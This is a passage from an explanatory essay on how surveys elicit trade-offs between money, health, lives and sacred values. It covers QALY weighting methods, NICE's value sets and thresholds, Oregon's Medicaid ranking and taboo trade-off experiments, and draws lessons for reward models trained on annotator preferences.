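A reward model cannot represent such a gap. If response B scores two points more than response A, moving from A to B gains two points and moving back loses two. Annotators who compare two new responses may not think of either as something they already have. But chatbot users do have a starting point, and they may object strongly when an update reduces helpfulness to improve safety. Weights fitted to annotators' comparisons could therefore underestimate how much users mind losing what they are used to.

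### Whether the preference exists before the question

Economists who run these surveys usually assume that people already have a preference and that a good question will reveal it. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference while they answer, using whatever the question makes prominent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic reported preference reversal in 1971 and later reproduced it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical version, one bet gives an 8-in-9 chance of $4 and another gives a 1-in-9 chance of $40. Most people choose the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the second. Someone with one fixed value for each bet would choose the bet they priced higher. Setting a price seems to draw people's attention to the size of the prize, while choosing seems to draw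 it to the chance of winning. Annotators might likewise imply one exchange rate when they choose between responses and another when they rate them.

The question's format matters in environmental surveys too. Desvousges and colleagues also asked 1,607 people about a programme to reduce the harm from oil spills. When the questionnaire offered the programme for $1,000, 34% agreed to pay, but when it asked people to name their own amount, only 3% named $1,000 or more. Carson explains such gaps by arguing that formats create different incentives, so even people with settled preferences should answer them differently. That could account for some difference, but it is hard to believe that a third of shoppers in Atlanta would have paid $1,000. Many of them seem more likely to have said yes because they were agreeing with the questionnaire.

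Two years after the Exxon Valdez survey, another organisation gave the same questionnaire to a new national sample and got almost identical estimates. This stability shows that the procedure is reliable, but not that people had the preference before the survey. Settled preferences would explain the match, but the same maps, photographs and arguments could also have led a new group of people to construct the same answer.

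At one extreme, Hausman argues that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly" and that the data are therefore useless. Carson accepts that people make mistakes and that questions influence them, but says the same is true in markets. He argues that analysts at some point have to respect the trade-offs people make in a setting that helps them decide carefully. His position can hold even if people form their preferences during the survey, but someone has to defend the choice of setting, because a different one might have produced a different price.

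If annotators already have an exchange rate, more labels and better checks should bring the learned weights closer to it. If they construct one as they answer, the instructions, the rating scale and the order of the examples all affect it, and more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the rate produced by that setup. Developers could find out how much this matters by asking similar groups of annotators about the same trade-off in two formats.

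### Scope tests for preference data

The NOAA panel's conditions also show how much less careful ordinary annotation is than the surveys Carson defends. The Deepwater Horizon team spent more than three years on design and used nearly 150 trained interviewers to collect one vote from each household. Annotators typically judge many responses in a session, without a long briefing on each subject. If quantity sometimes has little effect on answers even in careful surveys, developers shouldn't assume that it affects annotators' judgments.

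Whitfill and Slocum checked the quality of their dollar values, but not with a scope test, which measures whether values change with quantity. The values had a smooth distribution, a high and a low example looked sensible, and a model trained on the values predicted ones it hadn't seen with 56% less error than a model trained on simple preferences. If the annotators had ignored quantity throughout, a model could still have learned to predict their answers well without using it.

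Developers could run a simple scope test on preference data by showing one group of annotators a piece of medical advice intended for 10 patients, showing another group the same advice for 1,000 patients, and asking both groups how much it is worth to correct a dangerous mistake in it. It is better to vary the number of patients than the number of mistakes, because a second mistake may do little further harm to a patient already misled by the first.

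A simple choice between the correct and mistaken versions would not work, since nearly everyone in both groups would choose the correct one. The developers would need to make the correct version worse in some other way, such as by making it harder to read, and measure how much clarity each group would give up to keep it correct. The groups also need to be separate, because an annotator who sees both 10 and 1,000 may respond to the contrast, but annotators usually judge one prompt at a time.

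If the two groups give the same answer, the data may still show that annotators dislike dangerous mistakes, but not how that concern should grow with the number of people at risk. A reward model trained on this data will apply some rate anyway, so the developers will have to set that rate themselves or find a question that people answer differently when that number changes.

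## Trading years of life for health

Health economists can ask people how many years of life, or how much of their chance of survival, they would give up for better health. The answers supply the health weights in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and each weight is an exchange rate between health and time. Unlike answers about what people would pay, these answers don't depend on how rich people are or whether they trust the government to spend their taxes well.

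### Four ways to elicit a weight

In a time trade-off, an interviewer offers a person a choice between ten years with a health problem and a shorter life in full health, then varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If a year in full health has a weight of 1 and a year with the health problem has a weight of w, then settling on seven years means 10 × w = 7 × 1, so w is 0.7.

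In a standard gamble, people risk their lives instead of shortening them. They can either keep the health problem for certain or accept a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills them immediately. If they are indifferent when p is 0.8, then w = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

In a person trade-off, people compare health benefits to others. Suppose someone thinks that curing ten people of a condition for a year is as good as giving one person an extra year in full health. If a year in full health is worth 1 and a year with the condition is worth w, then 10 × (1 − w) = 1, so w is 0.9. This question comes closest to the decisions a health service makes, but the answers depend on views about fairness as well as on how bad the condition is.

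In a discrete choice experiment with duration, people choose between pairs of lives that differ in both health and length. Researchers then fit a random utility model to the choices. If each healthy year adds 0.4 to utility and severe pain takes away 0.12 a year, the weight for a year with severe pain is (0.4 − 0.12) / 0.4 = 0.7. Respondents don't have to find an exact point of indifference, but the weight is a ratio of coefficients, and such ratios are hard to estimate precisely.

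### States worse than being dead

Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in certain health states, so those states need negative weights. An ordinary time trade-off can't produce a negative weight, because respondents can't choose fewer than zero years of healthy life.

The methods review *Time trade-off* describes the older British procedure, in which people compare immediate death with a life that includes some years in the bad state and some in full health. If someone considers four bad years and six healthy ones together as good as dying now, then 4w + 6 = 0, so the weight of a bad year, w, is −1.5. Someone who needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad year has a weight of −9. To stop a few such answers from dominating the average, researchers often divided the healthy years by all ten years instead of by the bad years, which turns −1.5 into −0.6. This keeps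 weights above −1, but the result is no longer the exchange rate the person gave.

Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested a procedure that needs no rescaling. It starts as an ordinary time trade-off. If a person gives up all ten healthy years, the interviewer offers a new choice between up to ten years in full health and ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. If six healthy years are as good as the longer life, then 6 = 10 + 10w, so w, the weight of a year in the bad state, is −0.4. The lowest possible weight is −1, for someone who would rather die now than live the ten good years and then the ten bad ones.

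The equation assumes that the bad years are equally bad whatever came before them. Averages can also hide a lot of disagreement about severe states. For the worst state in the test, the mean weight among 121 people in Rotterdam was −0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.61, and answers clustered at 0 and −1.

### From interviews to a national value set

In the EQ-5D questionnaire, patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 health states. A value set is a formula that gives every state a weight.

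For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults using the composite time trade-off. Each person valued ten of the study's 102 health states. A value set of this kind starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. If moderate pain takes away 0.1 and slight anxiety 0.05, a person with both has a weight of 0.85. Each of the five dimensions has four levels of problem, so the researchers have only 20 amounts to estimate. Their model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the interview allowed nothing lower.

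Much like a small reward model, this method learns weights from judgments of some cases and applies them to many that nobody judged. The simple formula makes this possible, but it assumes that pain lowers the weight by the same amount whether or not the person can walk.

Researchers published a value set for England in 2018, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the English health service, declined to use it. Independent reviewers had found too many answers at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, which were the easiest values to reach in the interview. Some people also gave worse health states higher weights than better ones. The researchers disputed some of these criticisms.

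*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the protocol for the new study, therefore included weekly checks on interviewers. Participants also saw the ranking their answers implied and could flag any answers they would reconsider, which the researchers then left out. Developers could similarly show annotators the exchange rates their choices imply and let them withdraw choices.

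The new set, which NICE has used since 27 August 2026, gives more weight to anxiety, depression and difficulty with usual activities than the British set from the 1990s did. In *EQ-5D population norms for England* (2026), Cheng, Li and Thakumar scored 7,169 people's questionnaires with both the new set and the rejected one. The overall averages were almost the same, at 0.891 and 0.885. But among people who said their health was very bad, the new set averaged 0.243 and the rejected set 0.313, so the choice of set matters most for the sickest patients.

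### Different weights from the same people

If these methods all measured the same exchange rate, a person should give the same weight whichever one researchers used. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, gave 97 students in Rotterdam both a time trade-off and a standard gamble for three states of health:

| State | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected gamble |
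| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Worst | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

The gamble gave higher weights for every state, as it had in earlier studies. According to *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, each method also measures how people feel about what they give up. Someone who hates risk will refuse a gamble even if their health is poor, which raises the weight. The weight from a time trade-off is lower for people who care little about distant years, because they give them up easily.

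Loss aversion can raise the weights from both the time trade-off and the gamble. Suppose a person imagines already having the health problem, and losses count twice as much as gains. Let w be the value of a year with the problem, where a healthy year is worth 1. If seven healthy years are the fewest they would accept in place of ten with the problem, they gain 7 × (1 − w) in health and feel a loss of 2 × 3 × w from the three lost years. Setting these equal gives w = 7/13, or about 0.54, while the usual calculation gives 0.7. In the gamble, people also tend to overweight small probabilities, so a small risk of death deters them more than its probability warrants.

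Lipman and colleagues used separate tasks to measure each student's loss aversion, treatment of probabilities and valuation of extra or lost years, then used these measurements to correct the weights. The median student counted losses about twice as much as gains. After correction, the difference between methods for the mildest state fell from 0.085 to 0.014, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant.

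This is good evidence that these effects explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers did not choose the corrections to close the gap. But when they replaced the measured curves with standard formulas, a gap of about 0.1 remained. The corrected weights are also surprisingly low. The weight for the mildest state is about 0.5 after correction, compared with a Dutch national value of 0.876, although the sample of young students may explain part of the difference. And if people really do mind losing years more than they value gaining health, their loss aversion may not be an error that the correction should remove.

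### Whether people trade a constant proportion of life

If someone would accept seven healthy years in place of ten in poor health, the resulting weight of 0.7 holds for any length of life only if they would also accept 14 healthy years in place of 20, and 28 in place of 40. Health economists call this assumption constant proportional trade-off. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) tested it in *The time horizon matters* by asking 101 people in London to value three descriptions of hip arthritis over ten years and over roughly their expected remaining lifetime, which averaged about 40 years.

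| Arthritis | Time trade-off, 10 years | Time trade-off, expected life | Gamble, 10 years | Gamble, expected life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

People gave up a larger share of a longer life, although the differences for mild arthritis were small enough to be due to chance. The weight for moderate arthritis fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when people considered the longer period. The benefit of a year free of the condition is 1 minus the weight, so it rose from 0.26 to 0.32, an increase of almost a quarter.

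Discounting is one possible explanation. If people value each year about 2% less than the year before, someone who gives up 2.6 of ten years should give up about 13 of 40, giving a weight of 0.68. But discounting can't explain why the weight for severe arthritis also fell in the gamble, because full health and arthritis last equally long there. Perhaps people expect severe pain to become harder to bear the longer it lasts. The Rotterdam results don't fit simple discounting either. Correcting for how the students valued different years lowered their time trade-off weights, whereas correcting for discounting should have raised them.

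### Oregon's ranking of treatments

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked about 1,600 combinations of condition and treatment by cost per unit of health gained and released a draft list in May 1990. The health weights came from a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents, who rated health states from 0 to 100 without having to give anything up.

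The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved a patient's health by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. Removing an inflamed appendix cost about $5,744 and improved health by 0.97 for 48 years, a gain of 46.6 QALYs. Tooth capping therefore cost $119 per QALY and appendix removal $123, so tooth capping ranked slightly higher. Many people found this absurd, and the commission withdrew the list.

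The ranking implied that about 145 capped teeth are worth one life saved from appendicitis, not that one tooth matters as much as a life. The state could have paid for both treatments, so the order would have mattered only if the money had run out between them. Some of the cost and duration estimates were crude, but Hadorn thought better data would not have been enough, because the formula left out the strong duty people feel to rescue someone who is about to die.

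The health economist Erik Nord blamed the ratings, because a person may rate life with a bad tooth at 92 out of 100 without accepting that curing a dozen such people for a year is as good as giving one person an extra year of life. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues tested a similar idea by eliciting students' health weights, then using each student's weights to construct choices between groups of patients that the student should have found equally good. The students were rarely indifferent and usually favoured the sicker patients. Their weights for their own health therefore did not predict how they would divide care among others, even when the weights came from trade-offs rather than ratings.

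The commission produced a new list in 1991, in which cost had much less influence. It grouped treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by judgment, putting treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first. It then moved individual treatments by hand where their positions looked wrong. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, arguing that the survey ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people. Oregon removed the ratings, won approval in 1993 and started the programme in 1994.

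A reward model that adds up benefits could likewise let many small conveniences outweigh one serious harm. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but developers could check for it as Oregon's critics did, by listing very different outcomes that the model scores about equally and asking people whether they agree that the outcomes are about equally valuable.

### The disability objection

Suppose the value set gives life with paralysis a weight of 0.6, and a heart treatment would add ten years to the life of each of two patients, one of whom is paralysed. The treatment would gain six QALYs for the paralysed patient and ten for the other. A health service willing to pay £30,000 per QALY would spend up to £180,000 on the paralysed patient and up to £300,000 on the other. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the patient first has the bad luck to be disabled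 and then gets lower priority for life-saving care as a result.

Raising the weight for paralysis to 1 would make the two lives count equally, but a cure for paralysis would then be worth nothing. Experts faced this conflict in some early questions about the global burden of disease. They had to say how many blind people's lives would have to be extended to equal extending the lives of 1,000 sighted people, and also how valuable it was to cure blindness. Someone who valued all lives equally would answer 1,000 to the first question but could still value a cure. The procedure treated those answers as inconsistent and required participants to revise them.

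Many disabled people rate their own lives higher than the public does, so some critics want value sets to use their answers. This would reduce the penalty for care that extends disabled people's lives, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of treating the disability.

Another reply is to stop using the same weights for extending life and for improving health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, also reports "equal value of life years gained". This measure gives every added year the same weight, whoever lives it, and keeps the ordinary weights for improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway. It answers the objection about the heart treatment. The disadvantage is that a drug gets the same credit for five added years in terrible health as for five in good health.

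The new UK value set gives most states of ill health higher weights than the old one, so extending life with an illness gains more QALYs and curing the illness gains fewer. Suppose an illness's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.55. A drug that adds two years of life with the illness now gains 1.1 QALYs, up from 0.8, while a drug that cures it for two years gains 0.9, down from 1.2. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions and found that the cost per QALY fell by an average of 11.1% for cancer drugs but rose by 61.4% for non-cancer drugs that improve health without extending life.

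In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out under the new value set. It argues the new set is more accurate and says it will promote existing flexibilities in its methods. One existing adjustment multiplies the QALYs from treating especially severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. This raises the value of treating those patients without changing anyone's health weight, but NICE doesn't expect the new set to change which multiplier most treatments get.

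### What an institution will pay for a QALY

The health weights come from members of the public, but in England the exchange rate between money and QALYs is a policy decision. For two decades NICE generally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 NICE announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in April 2026. It still uses other rates in special cases, such as £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases.

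According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the increase came with a trade deal in which Britain agreed to spend more on medicines and the United States agreed to put no tariff on British drug exports for at least three years. New evidence about the public's values did not prompt the increase. OHE welcomed the higher threshold but asked for a more systematic way of setting it. The government also proposed giving ministers the power to tell NICE which threshold to use.

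A drug's chances now depend on changes to both exchange rates. A drug that improves health without extending life might have cost £20,000 per QALY, at the bottom of the old range. If that cost rises by the average of 61%, it will be about £32,000, near the top of the new range. For a cancer drug that used to cost £35,000 per QALY, the cost would fall to about £31,000, from above the old range to inside the new one.

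NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, and it expects the higher threshold to allow three to five more approvals a year. In November 2026 the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Whether patients gain overall depends on where the money comes from. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service gained a QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that estimate is still roughly right and the overall budget does not grow, paying £35,000 for one QALY means giving up more than two elsewhere.

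The OECD's proposed value of a statistical life (VSL), $7.1 million for its member countries, implies a much higher price per QALY than NICE's range. If the typical person in the underlying studies has 40 years left at an average health weight of 0.9, that is 36 QALYs at about $197,000 each. This is roughly £150,000, more than four times the top of NICE's range, and discounting future years would widen the gap. The British Treasury's guidance for other public spending uses £70,000 per QALY, twice NICE's upper figure.

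A VSL estimates what people would give up for their own safety, while NICE's threshold is supposed to reflect what other patients lose when the health service pays for a new drug. Even so, if one department will pay £70,000 for a QALY that the health service can gain for £35,000, moving money to the health service should improve more lives. Asking people directly what they would pay for a QALY hasn't settled which figure is right. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, tried three ways of eliciting this amount and found that the results differed considerably.

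## Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Oregon's critics objected to where particular treatments ranked. Some exchanges offend people whatever the rate, and psychologists have tried to find out which ones do and what happens when someone proposes them.

### Relationships that exclude prices

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that people organise their dealings with each other in four basic ways, each of which allows different comparisons:

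| Kind of relationship | What people can compare | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communal sharing | Who belongs and who doesn't | A family meal |
| Authority ranking | Who or what comes first | An army |
| Equality matching | Who owes how many turns | A car pool |
| Market pricing | Ratios between unlike goods | Wages and prices |

An exchange rate is a ratio, so it makes social sense only in market pricing. Suppose five people share a car pool, and one of them proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her Mercedes is more comfortable. She is asking the others to count a ride in her car as 8/5 of a ride in theirs. People make similar calculations without offence when they buy a car, but her proposal is offensive because it applies market pricing to an arrangement based on equal turns. A mother who billed her child $30 an hour for nursing would cause much more offence,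 because their relationship is based on communal sharing, which is furthest from market pricing. The reverse mistake, treating a customer like family, may just seem nice.

Cultures differ in which goods they consider acceptable to price. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to pay for a wife or a slave, but found it bizarre to ask the price of a millet field. The Moose people of what is now Burkina Faso were so struck by how much their French colonisers bought and sold that they developed a myth in which French parents give their grown children an itemised bill for their upbringing. Preference data from annotators in one country may therefore contain refusals to trade that annotators elsewhere would find strange.

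Fiske and Tetlock support the theory mostly with examples like these and some pilot data. The four models don't specify which goods belong to which model, so an observer may have to see what offends people before knowing which model they are applying. The theory does explain why people can make a trade-off every day and still resent being asked about it. A lawyer who often works late is choosing between her job and her marriage, but because working late is routine, she doesn't notice the choice until a partner at her firm asks her to stay on the night of her anniversary dinner.

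Later experiments compare taboo trade-offs, such as a child's life against money, with routine and tragic ones. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, such as money and a cleaner's time. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as one child's life and another's.

### The hospital administrator

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) first asked students from campus political groups to judge routine purchases, such as food and legal advice, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The 12 libertarians were hardly bothered by either kind, while the socialists disliked even some of the routine purchases.

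In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Johnny, who is five, needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on the transplant or use the money for better equipment and for salaries that would attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too. Participants read either that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he found it very difficult and took a long time.

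When Robert spent the money on the hospital, outrage averaged 5.41. When he paid for Johnny's transplant, it averaged 2.45. In the tragic version, it hardly mattered which boy he saved (3.72 for Johnny and 3.81 for the other). But it did matter how he reached the decision:

| Average outrage | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Child or child | 4.37 | 3.18 |

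Participants respected Robert for agonising over which of two children to save, but held it against him when he agonised over whether to save a child or money. He got his best rating, 1.51 on a scale where lower is better, when he
chose Johnny over the money at once. The average for saving Johnny was 2.45, so the Robert who saved him after long thought must have scored around 3.4. Participants therefore disapproved of his deliberation even when they approved of his choice. Quick decisions were always described as easy and slow ones as hard, so the experiment can't show whether participants objected to the time he took or to his finding the choice hard.

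If annotators judge chatbots in the same way, they will mark down a response that openly weighs a child's life against a budget, even if it reaches the conclusion they want. Training would then teach the model to avoid weighing such values openly, whatever exchange rate its answers imply.

Tetlock and colleagues also looked for "moral cleansing", in which people who have encountered a forbidden thought reaffirm the value it threatened. Participants were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign after the taboo version (4.88 out of 7) than after the tragic one (4.06), and most willing when Robert had thought hard about the money (5.33). In the first experiment, students rated how keen they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights, some before seeing the list of taboo deals and others after. Among mainstream liberals and conservatives,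 the average rating was about 4.4 before and 5.6 after.

Participants didn't actually have to volunteer for anything. The researchers also allow for a more ordinary explanation, that the scenarios convinced people that organs were scarce or that the proposal might pass. Under either explanation, answering one question changed how people answered another. A prompt about selling organs could likewise affect how much weight annotators give to safety or dignity in the next few prompts.

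### Easy choices that feel bad

Participants wanted Robert to find it easy to choose a child over money, and people who face such choices themselves do seem to find them easy. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, gave scenarios to 84 students in Zurich and, in a second experiment, to 130 more. In one taboo scenario, the head of a village that has recently flooded must choose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square. A tragic scenario set factory workers' safety against pollution, and the routine one was a choice between two jobs. Students rated the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 7:

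| Trade-off | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.11 |
| Routine | 2.89 | 3.77 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.64 |

The taboo choices were the easiest, but in the first experiment they felt slightly worse than the routine one. In the second, the difference in feeling was small enough to be due to chance. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut by giving people one sufficient reason, so they can ignore the rest. They cite *What's bad is easy*, in which Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin used 22 scenarios and also found that people disliked taboo decisions but thought them easy.

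An ordinary random utility model may explain this without the shortcut. Nearly everyone strongly preferred flood protection to the facelift, and the model predicts an easy choice when one option is far better. The tragic options were much closer in value, so choosing between them would be hard for anyone. The flood scenario also produced most of the effect in the first experiment. The other taboo scenario, about safety at work, scored 2.85 for difficulty, almost the same as the choice of jobs at 2.89. A fairer test would compare taboo choices with routine ones that are just as one-sided.

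### When a better offer makes things worse

People who place a large but finite weight on a sacred value and people who refuse to trade it can respond the same way to a small offer, but their responses should differ as the offer improves. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

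Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no Palestinian refugees. In the second, the United States would also give Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of this money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. That concession had little material value, because the deal already kept the refugees out.

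The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they ruled out a compromise however great the benefit, rather than merely opposing it. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four fifths of the refugees. Adding money or another benefit reduced opposition among non-absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced both among absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust. If 20% would have reacted that way to the basic deal, the share would fall to about 11%.

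In two of the experiments, the added benefit was a life in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of violence, instead of money, so absolutists seem to have objected to more than cash. The symbolic concessions did not make people more confident that a deal would be carried out successfully, which counts against the idea that the concessions worked by making the deal look more practical. Still, the researchers didn't assign anyone to be an absolutist, and absolutists surely differed from their neighbours in other ways that could affect how they responded to an offer.

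Two studies tested taboo trade-offs on a much newer issue, Iran's nuclear programme. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found that some Iranians disapproved more of a deal when it included money. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, including many who lived abroad. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Other versions added $40 billion for Iran or threatened Iran with further sanctions if it refused.

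Of the 1,418 people who read about nuclear energy, 14% said Iran shouldn't stop its programme, however great the benefits. These people approved less of the deal, and expected more public anger, when it came with money or a threat. Those who read about nuclear weapons showed no such pattern.

This is weaker evidence than the Israeli and Palestinian results. The researchers combined the money and the threat into one group after finding no significant difference between them, and the drop in approval was barely significant on a one-sided test. Only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred, too few to detect a modest effect, and a direct comparison didn't establish that energy and weapons differed. The researchers also tested whether absolutists were just more suspicious of the sweetened deals, but controlling for how misleading people thought a deal was didn't change the results.

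### What backfiring does to a weight on money

In a simple choice model, the probability that someone accepts a deal with a payment of m is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × m))

where a is the value of the deal without the payment and b is the weight on money. With any positive b, a bigger payment makes acceptance more likely. If the payment makes acceptance less likely, the only b that fits is negative, which implies that the same person would rather have a lower salary.

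A better model lets the effect of money depend on what the money is for. Suppose a is −1, so the person accepts the deal without payment 27% of the time. In an ordinary sale, the payment would add 0.5 and raise acceptance to 38%. If offering money for something sacred also subtracts 1.5, the total is −2 and acceptance falls to 12%. Statistical models of taboo aversion add a term of this kind. A neural reward model could in principle learn the same effect because it scores a whole response, but a fixed weighted sum of separate objectives can't express it.

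These numbers are invented, and the studies didn't test how the penalty changes as the payment grows. Each compared deals with and without an added benefit, not deals offering different amounts, such as $1 billion and $2 billion. A large enough payment would outweigh a fixed penalty, but no payment would outweigh a penalty that grows faster than the value of the money. Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would vote for the deal, so their results show that the reaction got worse but not how much acceptance would fall.

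Pooling the annotators' responses would make these differences hard to see. If a payment adds 0.5 for half the annotators and subtracts 0.5 for the other half, the fitted weight on money will be close to zero, and a developer could conclude that nobody cares about money.

### How absolute the refusals are

People who say they would never trade a value may not mean it entirely literally. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such people are stating a rule about actions rather than judging outcomes. If so, people with a rule against destroying forests should care less about how much forest is lost, and they do tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. Lim and Baron found the same patterns in Malaysia, Singapore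 and the United States, so the patterns aren't limited to American students.

A rule about actions might also explain why some people won't cause the extinction of two species to prevent the extinction of twenty. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were more reluctant to cause this kind of harm than to let it happen. But the evidence is mixed, since Tanner and Medin, in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, reported no such difference.

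In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people keep to these refusals after looking for exceptions. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, students called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them for a benefit that would justify each of the actions they had refused. Students could think of one in about half of these cases, but they changed only about 10% of their refusals. In a later experiment with a control condition, the share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the issues where people had looked for counterexamples, and stayed the same on the others.

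Low probabilities had a bigger effect. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few of the people who ate it or wipe out wild species, among other harms. These are the shares of cases in which they approved the wheat when its benefit was certain:

| Chance of harm | Said they would accept no harm | Said they could accept some |
| --- | --- | --- |
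| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If a harm were infinitely bad, a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of it would be infinitely bad too, and nobody in the middle column should have approved. Perhaps they rounded such a small chance down to zero. But a further experiment varied both the amount and the probability of harm, and people with protected values responded to each about as much as other people did. That contradicts their claim that quantity doesn't matter. However, the table they filled in listed 1, 5, 25 and 125 instances of harm together, which may have drawn their attention to quantity, as choice experiments do.

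The order of the questions also affected people's answers. They accepted 36% of the risks that touched their protected values when they rated specific risks first, but only 18% when they first said which values were absolute. Having just declared a value absolute, they may have tried to be consistent. This suggests that written guidelines for collecting preference data could lead annotators to accept fewer risks by asking them to affirm a principle before they start, even if their values stay the same.

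Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest measuring people's trade-offs at small amounts and low probabilities, then extrapolating to larger ones, but leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation. Extrapolating this way also has the same weakness as applying a value of a statistical life to large risks.

Describing a trade-off differently can make people less resistant to it, even when the amounts stay the same. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when it is presented as a routine or tragic one. Robert's choice could easily be presented as tragic. The equipment and doctors he could buy for $1 million would presumably save other patients, so an equally accurate account would set Johnny's life against theirs. *The Cost of Conviction* describes studies that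 found the opposite effect, in which presenting an issue in terms of sacred values instead of consequences made people less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage. Reward models trained on different descriptions of Robert's budget could therefore learn different weights, even if the same annotators labelled both sets of data.

Ginges and colleagues doubt that experiments giving students unrealistic scenarios show how people treat the values central to their lives. They have a point, since nobody in the wheat experiment was asked to leave home. But many of the settlers and refugees who ruled out a compromise whatever the benefit became less hostile to it when the other side also gave up something sacred.

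## Answers from people who will not trade

A person who refuses every trade in a survey may be defending a sacred value, but there are other explanations. Suppose researchers offer residents a cheaper flood-defence plan that would lead to about one more death each decade. The plan would save each household €10, €50 or €100 a year, and six residents turn it down every time. Their answers look the same in the data:

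| Why the resident refuses | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| She thinks the city should find the savings elsewhere | Changing where the savings come from |
| She puts lives before any amount of money | Offering €1 million, which she also refuses |
| She puts lives first as long as she can pay her rent | Describing a bill that would leave her short |
| She never looked at the prices | Offering two equally safe plans at different prices |
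| She would accept €500 | Offering €500 |
| She can't rank the plans and keeps the one she has | Letting her postpone the choice |

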